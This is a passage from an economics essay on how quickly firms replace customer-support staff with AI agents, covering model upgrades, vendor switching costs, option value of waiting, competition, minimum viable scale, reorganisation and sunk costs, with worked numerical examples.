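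Testing matters because a model that is better on average can be worse at particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model. With each upgrade, performance got reliably worse on 4% to 15% of questions, depending on the test, even where the average score rose. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, almost entirely because the newer model was less exact about format. The 4% to 15% range is probably higher than a firm would see on routine work, since Xu and Wu picked tests on which the models were inconsistent. Still, a support team that upgraded its agent would have to check that it had not started to mishandle one kind of refund.

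The closest case to the support team comes from Verint, which sells software to contact centres. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced the model in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly questions from support staff during customer calls. Such replacements happen about every 12 months. Eleven models passed the company's checks, such as those on privacy, bias and cost, but two then failed because they could not keep to the required output format. The main replacement was cheaper and faster than the old model and at least as accurate. The old prompt worked about as well as rewritten ones, so most of the cost was in vetting and testing, and Verint can reuse its test questions next time. An agent that issues refunds by itself would need more testing than one that suggests answers to staff.

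Prompts do not always carry over so well. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that existing prompts can lose effectiveness as models change, and they had to adapt those of the business search application Tursio. The closest to a direct measurement of *ρ* is in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024). They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an older or a newer image generator, then ran the older group's prompts through the newer model. The unchanged prompts captured 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the new model. Rewriting the prompts automatically made the results worse. An upgrade capture of 0.51 would be low for a system nobody touched, but these people adapted within 25 minutes, so the other half took little time to collect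 too. The experiment dates from December 2023 and involved pictures, so it is only a rough guide to agents.

### What it costs to change the vendor

A firm may also have to change vendors to get the best model. Developers who buy through a marketplace seem to find this easy. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models, and found that demand for a new model settled within weeks and that popular apps used several models at once. Yet people kept paying more for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude had merits that the benchmark missed or whether branding or better integration kept its users. In Kim's data, only 8% of moves went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider.

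Price is a small obstacle to switching providers. Providers charge much less to reread text they have recently processed, and a firm loses this discount when it moves a conversation to a new provider. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found in tests that sending a history of 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one. The lost discount explains the whole difference, because the new provider charged 44% less than the old one for reading the same text afresh. A support team could avoid the charge by moving only new conversations.

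Companies with AI built into their operations report more trouble. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* describes an early 2026 survey by IBM and Oxford Economics in which 71% of 1,000 executives said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. In a 2026 survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, two-thirds of respondents had tried to move between AI platforms. Of these, 42% reported a smooth move, and the rest said that it failed or took much more effort than expected. Pipeline, a trade magazine, reports that 41% of leaders in the Zapier survey thought a switch would take two to five business days, and 13% thought one day. IBM and Zapier both sell products to firms worried about lock-in, and opinions are weaker evidence than Verint's tests. But changing a platform also means rebuilding connections and routines, so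 it plausibly costs far more than changing a model.

### Which improvements reach an installed agent

The support team would spend most of the $2 million on connecting its old record systems, and any later model could use those connections. If a new model answers the same conversations better or at a lower price, the team would gain nearly all of the improvement. Intercom reports a steady rise in Fin's resolution rate, which shows how customers can get better results without reinstalling anything. The team would gain less of the improvement from a model that can do new work, such as settling disputes, because the team would have to give it access to more systems and set new limits on what it may do.

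Even if an installed agent would capture every later improvement, the team can gain by waiting when installation itself is getting cheaper. Suppose the $2 million cost will fall to $1.5 million next year. The team would then gain about $0.2 million by waiting. At a yearly saving of $433,000, any expected fall of more than about 14% would justify a year's delay. AI may help cause such falls, since 43% of the code changes that Kim matched to retired models list an AI coding assistant as co-author.

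## The case that replacement will be fast

Waiting for a better model or steadier demand makes sense only if a firm could lose a lot by installing an agent too early. People who expect fast replacement doubt that the losses would be large, because they see an agent as something like a new hire. It uses the same screens, files and software as the staff, the firm pays for it by the month or by the conversation, and the firm can switch it off if it performs poorly.

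### Agents as new hires

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that some researchers expect advanced AI systems to serve as "drop-in remote workers". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that such workers would spread quickly. An AI with human-like abilities could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers struggle to tell good job candidates from bad ones, but a firm that has vetted one copy of a model can start as many more as it likes. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that an AI with the same abilities could too.

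In the option model, this corresponds to a tiny installation cost *I*, which makes the adoption threshold too low to delay anyone.

Dwarkesh argues that if AI workers would spread this easily, slow uptake must mean that today's models lack abilities employers need. He calls the usual explanation, that technology takes time to diffuse, "cope". He does not conclude that replacement is about to happen, and expects it to take a decade or two for AI to be able to do nearly all knowledge work.

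Dwarkesh illustrates what is missing with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Dwarkesh objects that labs prepare their slides differently, so each would have to pay to train its own model, and pay again for the next small task. A person learns such things from a few words of correction. He does not use the term, but this training is a sunk cost, since a model trained on one lab's slides may be of little use to another. If agents learned on the job as people do, firms would have few such costs.

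People who deploy agents today say that fitting them into a company takes a lot of work. In *How Do You Diffuse AI Into the Real World?*, a talk about AI in services businesses, Shenoy (2026) argues that firms have to change workflows, training and incentives around a model, and should give it more independence in stages instead of starting with an unproven "AI coworker". Peregian Digital Hub's *Agent deployment needs systems, context, workflow, and change work* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box. Levie notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched initiatives to help companies deploy agents, which they would hardly need to do if agents fitted into companies without this work.

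Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless expects fast replacement. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He says the range extends to five years because adoption will take years in some industries, although he suspects that AI capable of most jobs will exist well before then. In his view, slow diffusion only delays displacement. On the macrophage problem, he argues that AI companies collect the tasks their models fail and train the next model on them, so the vendor pays once to fill the gap for all customers. That works for weaknesses that many customers share, but much less well for one lab's slides or one retailer's refund rules. Anthropic sells agents, so Amodei is not a neutral forecaster.

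More recently, Amodei has stressed the work that stays with people. Fortune (2026) reports that he cited the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases demand, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If an agent resolves 60% of the support team's conversations, the same twenty people and the agent can together handle 25,000 a month instead of 10,000. If volume grew that much, the firm would install the agent without cutting any jobs. These considerations affect the employment date more than the installation date.

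### Rivals who move first

Amodei expects that if established companies are slow to adopt AI, startups will either help them install it or take their customers. A firm that waits may therefore lose its business before it adopts AI.

The threat from rivals has to be serious before it changes the decision. In the example of the retailer that may expand or cut back its contract, installing now was worth $0.2 million and waiting was worth $0.59 million. Suppose that installing now would keep rivals out, while a firm that waits may lose the contract. If the firm counts only the savings from the agent, it should wait unless the chance of losing the contract is above 66%. But if the contract also earns the firm profits worth $1 million today, the firm should install now if that chance is above 25%. Firms that compete for a few large clients therefore have more reason to hurry than firms that run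 support only for their own customers.

Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, analyse a similar race, in which the first firm to invest has an advantage. They find that the risk of investing second lowers the option value of waiting and can eliminate it. When each firm's investment also affects the other's profits, greater uncertainty can make firms invest sooner.

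Competition works differently when there are many small firms and none can lock in customers. Suppose that hundreds of outsourcing companies answer messages for retailers, and that *S* is the yearly margin a company gains from using an agent. When *S* rises high enough, more companies install agents and the price of support falls, so *S* never goes above some ceiling *S*\*. An installed agent is then worth

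*V*(*S*) = *S*/(*r* − *μ*) − *BS*^*β*,

where the second term is the profit that later entrants will take away. Two conditions determine the ceiling. Entry stops the margin from rising any further, so *V* must be flat at *S*\*. Companies also keep entering until they gain nothing by it, so *V*(*S*\*) must equal *I*. Solving the two together gives

*S*\* = *β*/(*β* − 1) × (*r* − *μ*)*I*,

which is the threshold for a firm with no competitors. This is the finding by John Leahy, published in 1993, that Maoz explained through the bad news principle. With a $2 million installation, a 10% discount rate, 20% volatility and no drift, both kinds of firm install at $312,000 a year. The firm without competitors gains $1.12 million by doing so. The outsourcing company gains nothing, because future entrants take the whole $1.12 million, but it would lose money by installing earlier.

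The economist Steven Grenadier modelled the cases in between in 2002 and found that competition destroys most of the value of waiting. In his model, a firm with few rivals holds back partly because new capacity lowers the price of what it already sells. If a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1.5%, a sole seller invests only at three times Leahy's threshold, while ten competing firms invest at 1.07 times. More rivals therefore lead firms to invest sooner, but not below Leahy's threshold, which is still well above break-even.

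Companies may also have less reason to race to adopt AI agents than Amodei suggests. If any company can rent the same agent next month, the first to adopt wins only the customers that move in the meantime. Low set-up costs also make it easy for rivals to catch up. Adopting first should matter most where clients sign long contracts or where a firm's agent improves with its own customer data.

### Installations that take a long time

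In 1996 the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that uncertainty can hasten investment when a project takes a long time to build, because a firm that waits for good news may be unable to act on it at once.

Suppose that connecting the support team's agent takes a year. The firm pays $0.2 million to start and the remaining $1.8 million a year later, when the agent begins work. By then the retailer has made its decision. If the retailer cuts back, the agent would save only $100,000 a year, so the firm abandons the project and loses just the $0.2 million. The table compares starting now with waiting for the retailer's decision.

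| Yearly saving if the retailer expands | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $0.48 million | $0.53 million |
| $500,000 | $1.48 million | $1.44 million |

When installation takes a year, a better good outcome strengthens the case for starting now, because a firm that waits for the good news loses a year of the higher savings. When installation was instant, raising the good outcome from $300,000 to $500,000 made no difference to the choice. The bad outcome also matters less than before, because the firm can abandon the project after paying only a tenth of the cost. A wider gap between good and bad outcomes can therefore be a reason to start.

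Uncertainty can speed up investment only if the delay is long. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. In this version, uncertainty discourages investment as usual if the delay is short enough, but if the delay is long, greater uncertainty first raises the profit level at which firms invest and then lowers it. In an extreme case in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, where the delay exceeds a certain length and the discount rate is zero, the firm invests at the same time and in the same amount as it would if it knew the future.

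Long projects can also give a firm more chances to wait. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* studies projects that earn nothing until they are complete but whose owners can adjust spending as news arrives. It concludes that ordinary discounted cash flow tests are inadequate for such projects because they treat the spending as fixed in advance. A bank that needs two years to connect an agent could start early and still finish late if it pauses halfway.

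People who expect fast replacement can't easily combine this argument with the idea of the drop-in worker. If an agent takes a week to set up, the delay is too short for uncertainty to speed up replacement. If it takes two years, the firm probably faces large sunk costs.

### Doubts about workers

The option model so far assumes that a firm without an agent can carry on as it is. But if staff leave or work increases, the firm has to recruit, and it can't recover that cost either.

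Suppose the support team has to replace twelve people who have left, and recruiting and training their replacements would cost $200,000. If it hires them, it can still install an agent later for the full $2 million. At 20% volatility, a firm with all its staff in place should wait until an agent would save $312,000 a year, but this firm should install one once the saving reaches about $225,000 a year. A hiring bill worth a tenth of the installation cost removes most of the reason to wait, because the firm has to spend money it can't recover whether it hires or installs. Replacement should therefore come sooner where turnover is high or the team is growing, and firms would leave vacancies unfilled instead of laying people off.

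Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, study how uncertainty about workers' productivity affects automation. During the pandemic, employers could not tell who would fall ill or when the next lockdown would come. In their model of the American economy, a firm with an unfilled job learns each period what it would cost to automate it. The firm automates if the robot's value, minus that cost, is greater than the value of keeping the vacancy open. When workers' future productivity becomes more uncertain, households save more and spend less, which makes automation less valuable. But robots do not get sick, so they also become more attractive relative to workers. With parameters based mostly on American data from 1985 to 2018, the second effect is larger, and automation rises.

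The result applies to uncertainty about workers. When workers in the model simply become less productive, the economy falls into a deep recession and firms automate less. Leduc and Liu also assume that the robots are immune to the shock, whereas a support manager may doubt an agent's reliability more than experienced staff's. In Xu and Wu's tests, each new model did reliably worse on some questions than the one it replaced. Uncertain demand raises the separate question of whether usage pricing suits a firm better than a fixed payroll.

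### Projects that can be undone

If a firm could get its money back, it would not need to wait. The more of the cost it can recover, the less reason it has to wait. The table assumes that the firm can sell the $2 million installation for some fraction of its cost and install again later at full price. As before, the discount rate is 10%, volatility is 20% and there is no drift.

| Share of cost the firm can recover | Install when the saving rises to | Sell when the saving falls to |
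|---|---|---|
| 0% | $312,000 | never |
| 75% | $291,000 | $106,000 |
| 95% | $255,000 | $152,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A firm that can recover three-quarters of its money still waits almost as long as one that can recover nothing. Even a firm that would lose only $100,000 should wait until the saving is 27% above break-even. Most of the reduction in waiting comes from recovering the last few per cent, so being able to undo a project is a weak argument for fast replacement unless the firm can undo it almost for free.

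Renting works better because the firm never pays a large sum upfront. So for an agent sold under usage pricing, the case for fast replacement depends more on the cost of integration than on whether the firm can cancel the subscription.

### Layoffs that cost every firm customers

A firm might also hesitate to replace workers because workers are customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why this would not stop competing firms even if they all foresaw the lost demand.

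In their model, each of *N* identical firms chooses the share *α* of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves *s*, the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI. Each further job is harder to automate, and the parameter *k* sets how quickly the difficulty grows. A laid-off worker recovers a share *η* of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products, so each automated job costs the industry *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* in sales. The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that cut the job bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss. It automates until the last job is no longer worth automating:

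*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. When they decide separately, each firm's choice is higher by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, a gap that grows with the number of competitors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms, AI that costs 30% of the wage, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3 and *k* = 1. Each job lost then costs the industry 35% of a wage in sales, but costs the firm responsible only 5%. Every firm automates 65% of its jobs, which raises its profit by 1.6% of a wage per job compared with no automation. If they all stopped at 35%, the gain would be 6.1%. A firm that stopped at 35% while the other six went on to 65% would make 2.9% of a wage per job less than if nobody had automated. Whatever the others do, a firm lowers its own profit by automating less than 65%.

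Better AI makes the problem worse. If an AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further to win market share, but these gains cancel out because every firm does the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider basic income, profit taxes, retraining, profit-sharing and bargaining, and find that only a tax on each automated task removes the excess automation. With the numbers above, the tax would be 30% of the wage.

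How much firms over-automate depends on *λ*, the share of their wages that workers spend within the industry. If *λ* were 0.05 instead of 0.5, firms would automate 69.5% of jobs and would jointly prefer 66.5%, a negligible difference. The lower *λ* may be more realistic for a single industry, since few workers spend half their income on their own industry's products.

The model also predicts how much work firms automate but not when, because they all choose once, at the same time, and know the saving and the demand in advance. It rules out fear of destroying their own market as a reason for firms to hold back, but it doesn't address the option value of waiting. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automation as largely irreversible, with large sunk costs, and these conditions make waiting valuable.

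Rivals' layoffs could even make a firm wait longer to replace its workers. In the model, lost sales lower the price but not the amount each firm produces, so an agent saves as much as before. If customers bought less instead, the support team would receive fewer messages and its agent would save less. A firm that expected this would see more risk in replacing workers now. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible.

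### Work that does not return to people

Replacement is also faster if it never reverses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. This cost includes the risk of errors, absence and resignations for people, and of unreliable output, broken rules and reputational damage for AI. The substitution principle is that moving a task from a person to an agent cuts the firm's costs exactly when the agent's risk-adjusted cost is lower.

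At the support team's prices, a conversation costs $0.99 with the agent and $7 with a person. Even if people made no mistakes, the agent would be cheaper unless its mistakes cost more than $6.01 per conversation on average. That would happen if, for instance, one conversation in fifty ended in a mistake costing more than about $300. The average cost of mistakes would easily stay below $6.01 for password resets but could exceed it for disputed insurance claims.

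Banerjee and colleagues then suppose that the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, that the human cost stays fixed and that switching costs are negligible. Under these assumptions, once giving a task entirely to AI is the cheapest choice, it remains so at every later date, because AI that is no more expensive than people today can't become more expensive than them later.

All three conditions are open to doubt. Wages may fall as displaced workers look for jobs, which would make people cheaper to employ. The cost of AI per resolved conversation may rise, as Gartner expects, and a new right to talk to a human would increase the compliance risk. Banerjee and colleagues present their results as conditional statements about what would be cheapest, not as forecasts.

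The assumption that there are no switching costs matters most for speed. Without them, a firm has no reason to delay, so it hands over the task on the cost date. The model therefore can't show that firms will move quickly, because it leaves out the main reason they might not. Adding switching costs, as Dixit's model does, delays the move to agents but also makes it harder to reverse.

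## The case that scale and reorganisation set the pace

In the third explanation, too little work or a long redesign is enough to slow replacement, even when demand is certain and waiting has no option value.

### A bakery with too little to check

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, illustrate the problem of scale with a small bakery. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking for spoiled ingredients. A camera and a computer vision system (AI that interprets images) could do this instead, saving 5 × 6% × $48,000 = $14,400 a year.

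Svanberg and colleagues put the cost of a production-ready system at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They also consider a "bare-bones" version, for which data and computing are free and a small team of engineers charges $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. With the five-year life and 5% discount rate that they assume, the full system costs the equivalent of $631,000 a year and the bare-bones one $159,000. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880 a year, so the full system pays for itself only in a bakery with about

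$631,000/$2,880 = 219 bakers,

and the bare-bones system needs about 55. This number is the minimum viable scale, the amount of work at which the system's average cost falls to the cost of the people.

Nothing in the example is uncertain, and most of the bare-bones cost is not sunk. Maintenance makes up 77% of it, and the bakery could stop paying for that at any time. But yearly maintenance alone costs more than eight times the saving, so the bakery has no reason to start. Cheaper AI models would not help, because the bare-bones figure already treats data and computing as free. The rest is the cost of engineers' labour, which coding agents might lower.

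Even a free system might not cut the wage bill. The checking adds up to 30% of one job, spread over five people, so the bakery would have to rearrange its shifts before it could pay for fewer hours. Sharing is more promising, because if 44 bakeries of this size shared one full system, each would pay about $14,300 a year, slightly less than it would save.

### How many firms have enough work

Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks across American business. They surveyed people who knew the tasks about the accuracy each one requires, estimated what a system that accurate would cost, and compared that cost with the pay of the staff who do the task in firms of each size. They found that automation was worthwhile for work that accounted for 23% of the pay for these tasks. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.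 With the bare-bones system, the 23% share rose only to 49%.

Those figures describe prices in 2022 and 2023, when a firm usually had to adapt a model to its own pictures, but the pattern behind them may last longer. Some tasks are not worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending more than $100 million. Because the range is so wide, each halving of the cost makes only a further portion of the work worth automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, adds that just 250 firms accounted for 85% of American private spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018.

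Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a choice of accuracy *a*. The firm picks the accuracy that minimises

[*δ*(1 − *r*(*a*)) + (1 − *δ*)] × (labour cost of the task) + *κ*(*a*, *Y*).

Here *δ* is the share of the task that depends on sight, *r*(*a*) is the share of that part the AI takes over, and *κ* is the cost of a system that handles an amount of work *Y* with accuracy *a*. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so a firm may do best to stop early and leave the hard cases to people.

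To estimate the costs, Li and colleagues adapted an image model under 80 combinations of task complexity, model size and amount of data. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes on these tasks. They also used GPT-4o to break the tasks into parts, and researchers checked the results. They then applied the model to US data on wages and firm sizes.

If every firm builds its own system, firms can profitably save 10.8% of the pay for automatable visual work, and full automation accounts for only 2.4 points of that. The figure rises to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does. Svanberg and colleagues had found a similar jump, from 23% to 88%. The drop from 23% to 10.8% for single firms comes from a different model of costs and doesn't mean that automation became less attractive after 2024. All these percentages are shares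 of a small part of the economy. Li and colleagues estimate that, even with full sharing, computer vision could profitably take over less than 4% of American labour costs.

The figures for shared systems are upper limits, because the calculation counts the fixed cost once per system and omits the cost of connecting each firm to it. Svanberg and colleagues also note that a system built for one firm's pictures may fail on another's, that firms may refuse to share data, and that a vendor has to win customers one by one. In their simulation, these services would take decades to reach their full potential if their scale grew by 5% a year.

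Firms no longer each have to build their own customer support system. Intercom has spread the cost of developing Fin over thousands of customers, though each customer still has its own integration cost. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) argues that AI lowers the minimum viable scale in many markets, which helps startups and small firms enter. But MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that adapts a chatbot to its private data. If few customers use it, the bank loses money, even though the AI is cheaper than staff for each conversation.

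The barriers to AI that firms name have changed. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that American manufacturers asked about 2021 named cost among their main barriers, along with a lack of clear uses and of skills. By contrast, Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, firms around New York that did not use AI rarely blamed cost. About half said AI did not suit their kind of work, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills to use it.

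The two surveys covered different firms, but the contrast fits a shift from building AI to renting it. It also weakens the fixed-cost argument, at least for light uses of AI. The New York survey asked about any use of AI in a business process, which may need little more than a subscription, whereas replacing a support team requires integration. Small firms that say their work doesn't suit AI may also mean that they do too little of any one task to make AI worthwhile.

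### A projection to 2035

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) turn the argument from scale into a forecast in *AI and Scale*. In their model, AI's advantage over people in a task depends on the cost of each extra unit of work and on whether the firm does enough of the task to cover the fixed cost of training or adapting an AI model. They took both costs from an experiment with image models. According to the March 2026 draft, a language model rated each visual task's complexity and tolerance for errors. They then fitted their model to American firms' use of computer vision in 2023 and assumed computing prices would keep falling at their recent rate.

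The model projects that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use computer vision by 2035. (This 23% is unrelated to the 23% of pay in the 2024 study.) The average adopter would therefore employ about five times as many people as the average non-adopter. The 60% counts everyone who works for an adopter, so it is a poor guide to how many people AI would replace. Scale explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over people, down from about three-quarters in the March draft.

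The March draft also projects that output will be about 7% higher by 2075 and that real wages will rise throughout. Workers' share of income first falls and then recovers. Early on, firms readily replace people with cheaper AI, so total spending on AI grows faster than the wage bill. Later, the remaining work is harder to hand over, and further falls in AI prices mostly reduce what firms spend on it.

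The projection's support for the scale view depends on the 2023 data. Fitting the model to actual adoption makes its starting point realistic, but something besides fixed costs may have held firms back that year. If some were waiting for clearer demand or better AI models, their caution could appear in the fitted model as a disadvantage of small scale. Computing prices may also be a poor guide to the pace, since engineers and data account for much of the cost and may get cheaper more slowly.

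### Redesigning the work

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. People do some steps by hand and others with AI's help, and AI can do several adjoining steps, called a chain, by itself. To refund a customer, for example, the support team reads the message, finds the order, applies the refund policy, makes the payment and replies. If the agent can do everything except apply the policy, a person has to take over partway through every case. If managers write the policy precisely enough for the agent to apply, the whole sequence becomes one chain. Demirer and colleagues expect AI's larger and probably later effects to come from reorganising production.

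Work of this kind can make a firm look less productive while it is under way. Li and colleagues cite the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who in 2021 called the result a productivity J-curve. Suppose four of the support team's twenty people spend three years writing down policies, testing the agent and redesigning everyone's jobs instead of answering customers. The other sixteen answer 8,000 conversations a month, so output falls from 500 conversations per employee to 400. In the fourth year the agent resolves 6,000 of 10,000 monthly conversations and eight people answer the rest, so output rises to 1,250 per employee.

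The four people spent three years producing new routines that are valuable to the firm, but ordinary statistics leave these out because the firm doesn't sell them. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the redesign. Afterwards it is too high, because the firm is earning a return on an unrecorded investment. A graph of measured productivity forms a J shape as it dips and then climbs.

Some evidence of this comes from American manufacturers. The Technology Policy Institute summarises a 2025 study by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who found that productivity fell after firms deployed AI but rose in the long run. In related survey work, they found that plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to be using AI by 2021. Comparing users with non-users at one date would exaggerate the dip, because the users were less productive to begin with.

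The redesign also raises the break-even saving, even if the firm knows exactly how long it will take. Suppose the support team pays $2 million for installation and saves nothing for three years, during which the four people cost $168,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, the firm needs to save $322,000 a year after that to break even, instead of $200,000 without the redesign. Uncertain demand has almost the same effect. In the option model, 20% volatility with no redesign gave an adoption threshold of $312,000. So if firms adopt only when the saving is about 1.6 times the simple break-even level, that alone doesn't show whether they are waiting to learn more about demand or allowing for a long redesign.

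At a saving of $433,000, the team should still install now, and its staff would shrink three years later. Reorganisation therefore does more to explain why the employment date lags the installation date than why the installation date lags the cost date.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat the slow pace as fixed, and they want researchers to study how to ease such bottlenecks, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

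Kapoor and colleagues state this as a founding thesis of STABL, their new research organisation, which plans to study the bottlenecks. Direct evidence is scarce, and research has mostly looked at individual workers and tasks. Autor (2026) writes in *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that "We know almost nothing about this so far", referring to whether adopting AI requires organisational change. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. Where that gap explains slow replacement, the obstacle is what agents can do, as Dwarkesh argues, and reorganising would not remove it.

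Amodei expects startups to take customers from slow adopters. This could shorten the delay, because a company that starts with agents has no old routines to redesign. But large clients with long contracts are slow to change suppliers.

### How to tell scale from option value

The scale view predicts that large sites install agents first, however volatile their work is. The option view predicts that, among sites of the same size, those with steady work install first. The support team's figures show where the predictions differ. At Fin's prices, each team member accounts for about $21,600 of the yearly saving. The table gives the smallest team for which a $2 million installation makes sense, again assuming a 10% discount rate and no growth in the saving.

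| Yearly volatility of the saving | Scale only | With option value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 people | 12 people |
| 20% | 10 people | 15 people |
| 40% | 10 people | 22 people |

Option value multiplies the minimum viable scale by the hurdle ratio. Both views predict that a team of eight keeps its staff and a team of fifty installs an agent, so comparing corner shops with large call centres cannot test for option value. The predictions differ for teams of 12 to 21 people. The option view gains support if teams of that size with steady demand have agents and those with volatile demand do not, and loses support if both kinds install agents at the same rate.

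Larger sites tend to have steadier demand. A call centre that serves a hundred retailers has smaller percentage swings in volume than one that serves a single retailer, because its clients' busy and quiet periods partly cancel out. A finding that large sites adopt first, such as the one in Lashkari and colleagues' projection, therefore fits both views until someone compares sites of equal size.

Volatile work could also stay with people because they are flexible, a reason unrelated to waiting. Svanberg and colleagues point out that staff can do other tasks when work is slack, whereas a specialised system sits idle. A firm that values this flexibility might keep its staff even if it could recover everything it spent on an agent.

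Changing the payment terms would separate the explanations more cleanly. Suppose a vendor replaces its $2 million upfront charge with a fee of $200,000 a year, cancellable at any time without penalty. For a firm that is sure of its future volume, the two offers cost the same, so on the scale view the smallest team worth automating remains ten people. On the option view, at 20% volatility, that minimum falls from fifteen people to ten, and teams of ten to fourteen should sign up as soon as the terms change. If the delay comes from redesigning jobs, the new terms would bring some contracts forward but would not shorten the years between signing and employing fewer people.

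## How much of the cost of installing agents is sunk

Agent projects combine upfront spending with fees that the firm can cancel. People who expect agents to replace workers quickly think the fees make up most of the cost. Whether they are right depends on how much a firm would lose if it installed an agent and then abandoned it.

### What a firm keeps after switching an agent off

Suppose the support team installs an agent, volume collapses, and the firm goes back to using only people.

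| Part of the project | When the firm pays | After switching the agent off, the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Mostly at the start | keeps better-organised records |
| Connections to old software | At the start, plus upkeep | loses the initial cost but stops paying for upkeep |
| Testing | At the start and after each model change | loses the cost, unless it reuses the tests on another agent |
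| Security and legal review | Mostly at the start | keeps general safeguards but loses the review of this vendor |
| Process redesign | Over months or years | keeps written policies but pays again to rearrange jobs |
| Training | At the start and for new staff | loses most of the cost |
| Severance | When staff leave | loses all of it and pays to recruit |
| Usage fees | As the agent works | stops paying, apart from any minimum commitment |
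| Human checking | As the agent works | stops paying once the checkers move to other work |

The firm could sell almost none of this, but some of it would still be useful. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) describes an American logistics company where seven people processed more than 100,000 repair invoices a year. Before an AI system could take over, the company had to remove repetitive invoice templates. Its experts then reviewed thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal work and explained each mistake. If the company dropped the system, it would keep the shorter list of templates, which would help people too, but it would lose most of the value of the hours spent explaining mistakes.

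Security spending also falls into two kinds. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that deploy AI under the threat of cyberattacks, distinguishes between spending that a firm can adjust each period, such as monitoring, and protections it has built up over years, such as limits on what each system can reach. A firm that switches off an agent can stop monitoring it, but the limits remain and also protect the firm's other systems.

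Firms can't always stop usage fees at once. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over budget. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises could not halt an agent's runaway spending in real time. A runaway agent could be expensive, but an extra week of ordinary use would cost the support team only about $1,400 at Fin's prices. A yearly commitment, such as the $42,000 for Agentforce's software seats, matters more.

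Having people check agents' work reduces the saving but adds little to the sunk cost. *McKinsey*, a Fortune article (Estrada, 2026), reports a rule of thumb from Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, the agent can be worth using once it succeeds more than 10% of the time, because checking ten attempts takes an hour and one success saves an hour. The rule ignores usage fees, which can be hard to predict. Hämäläinen says the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another.

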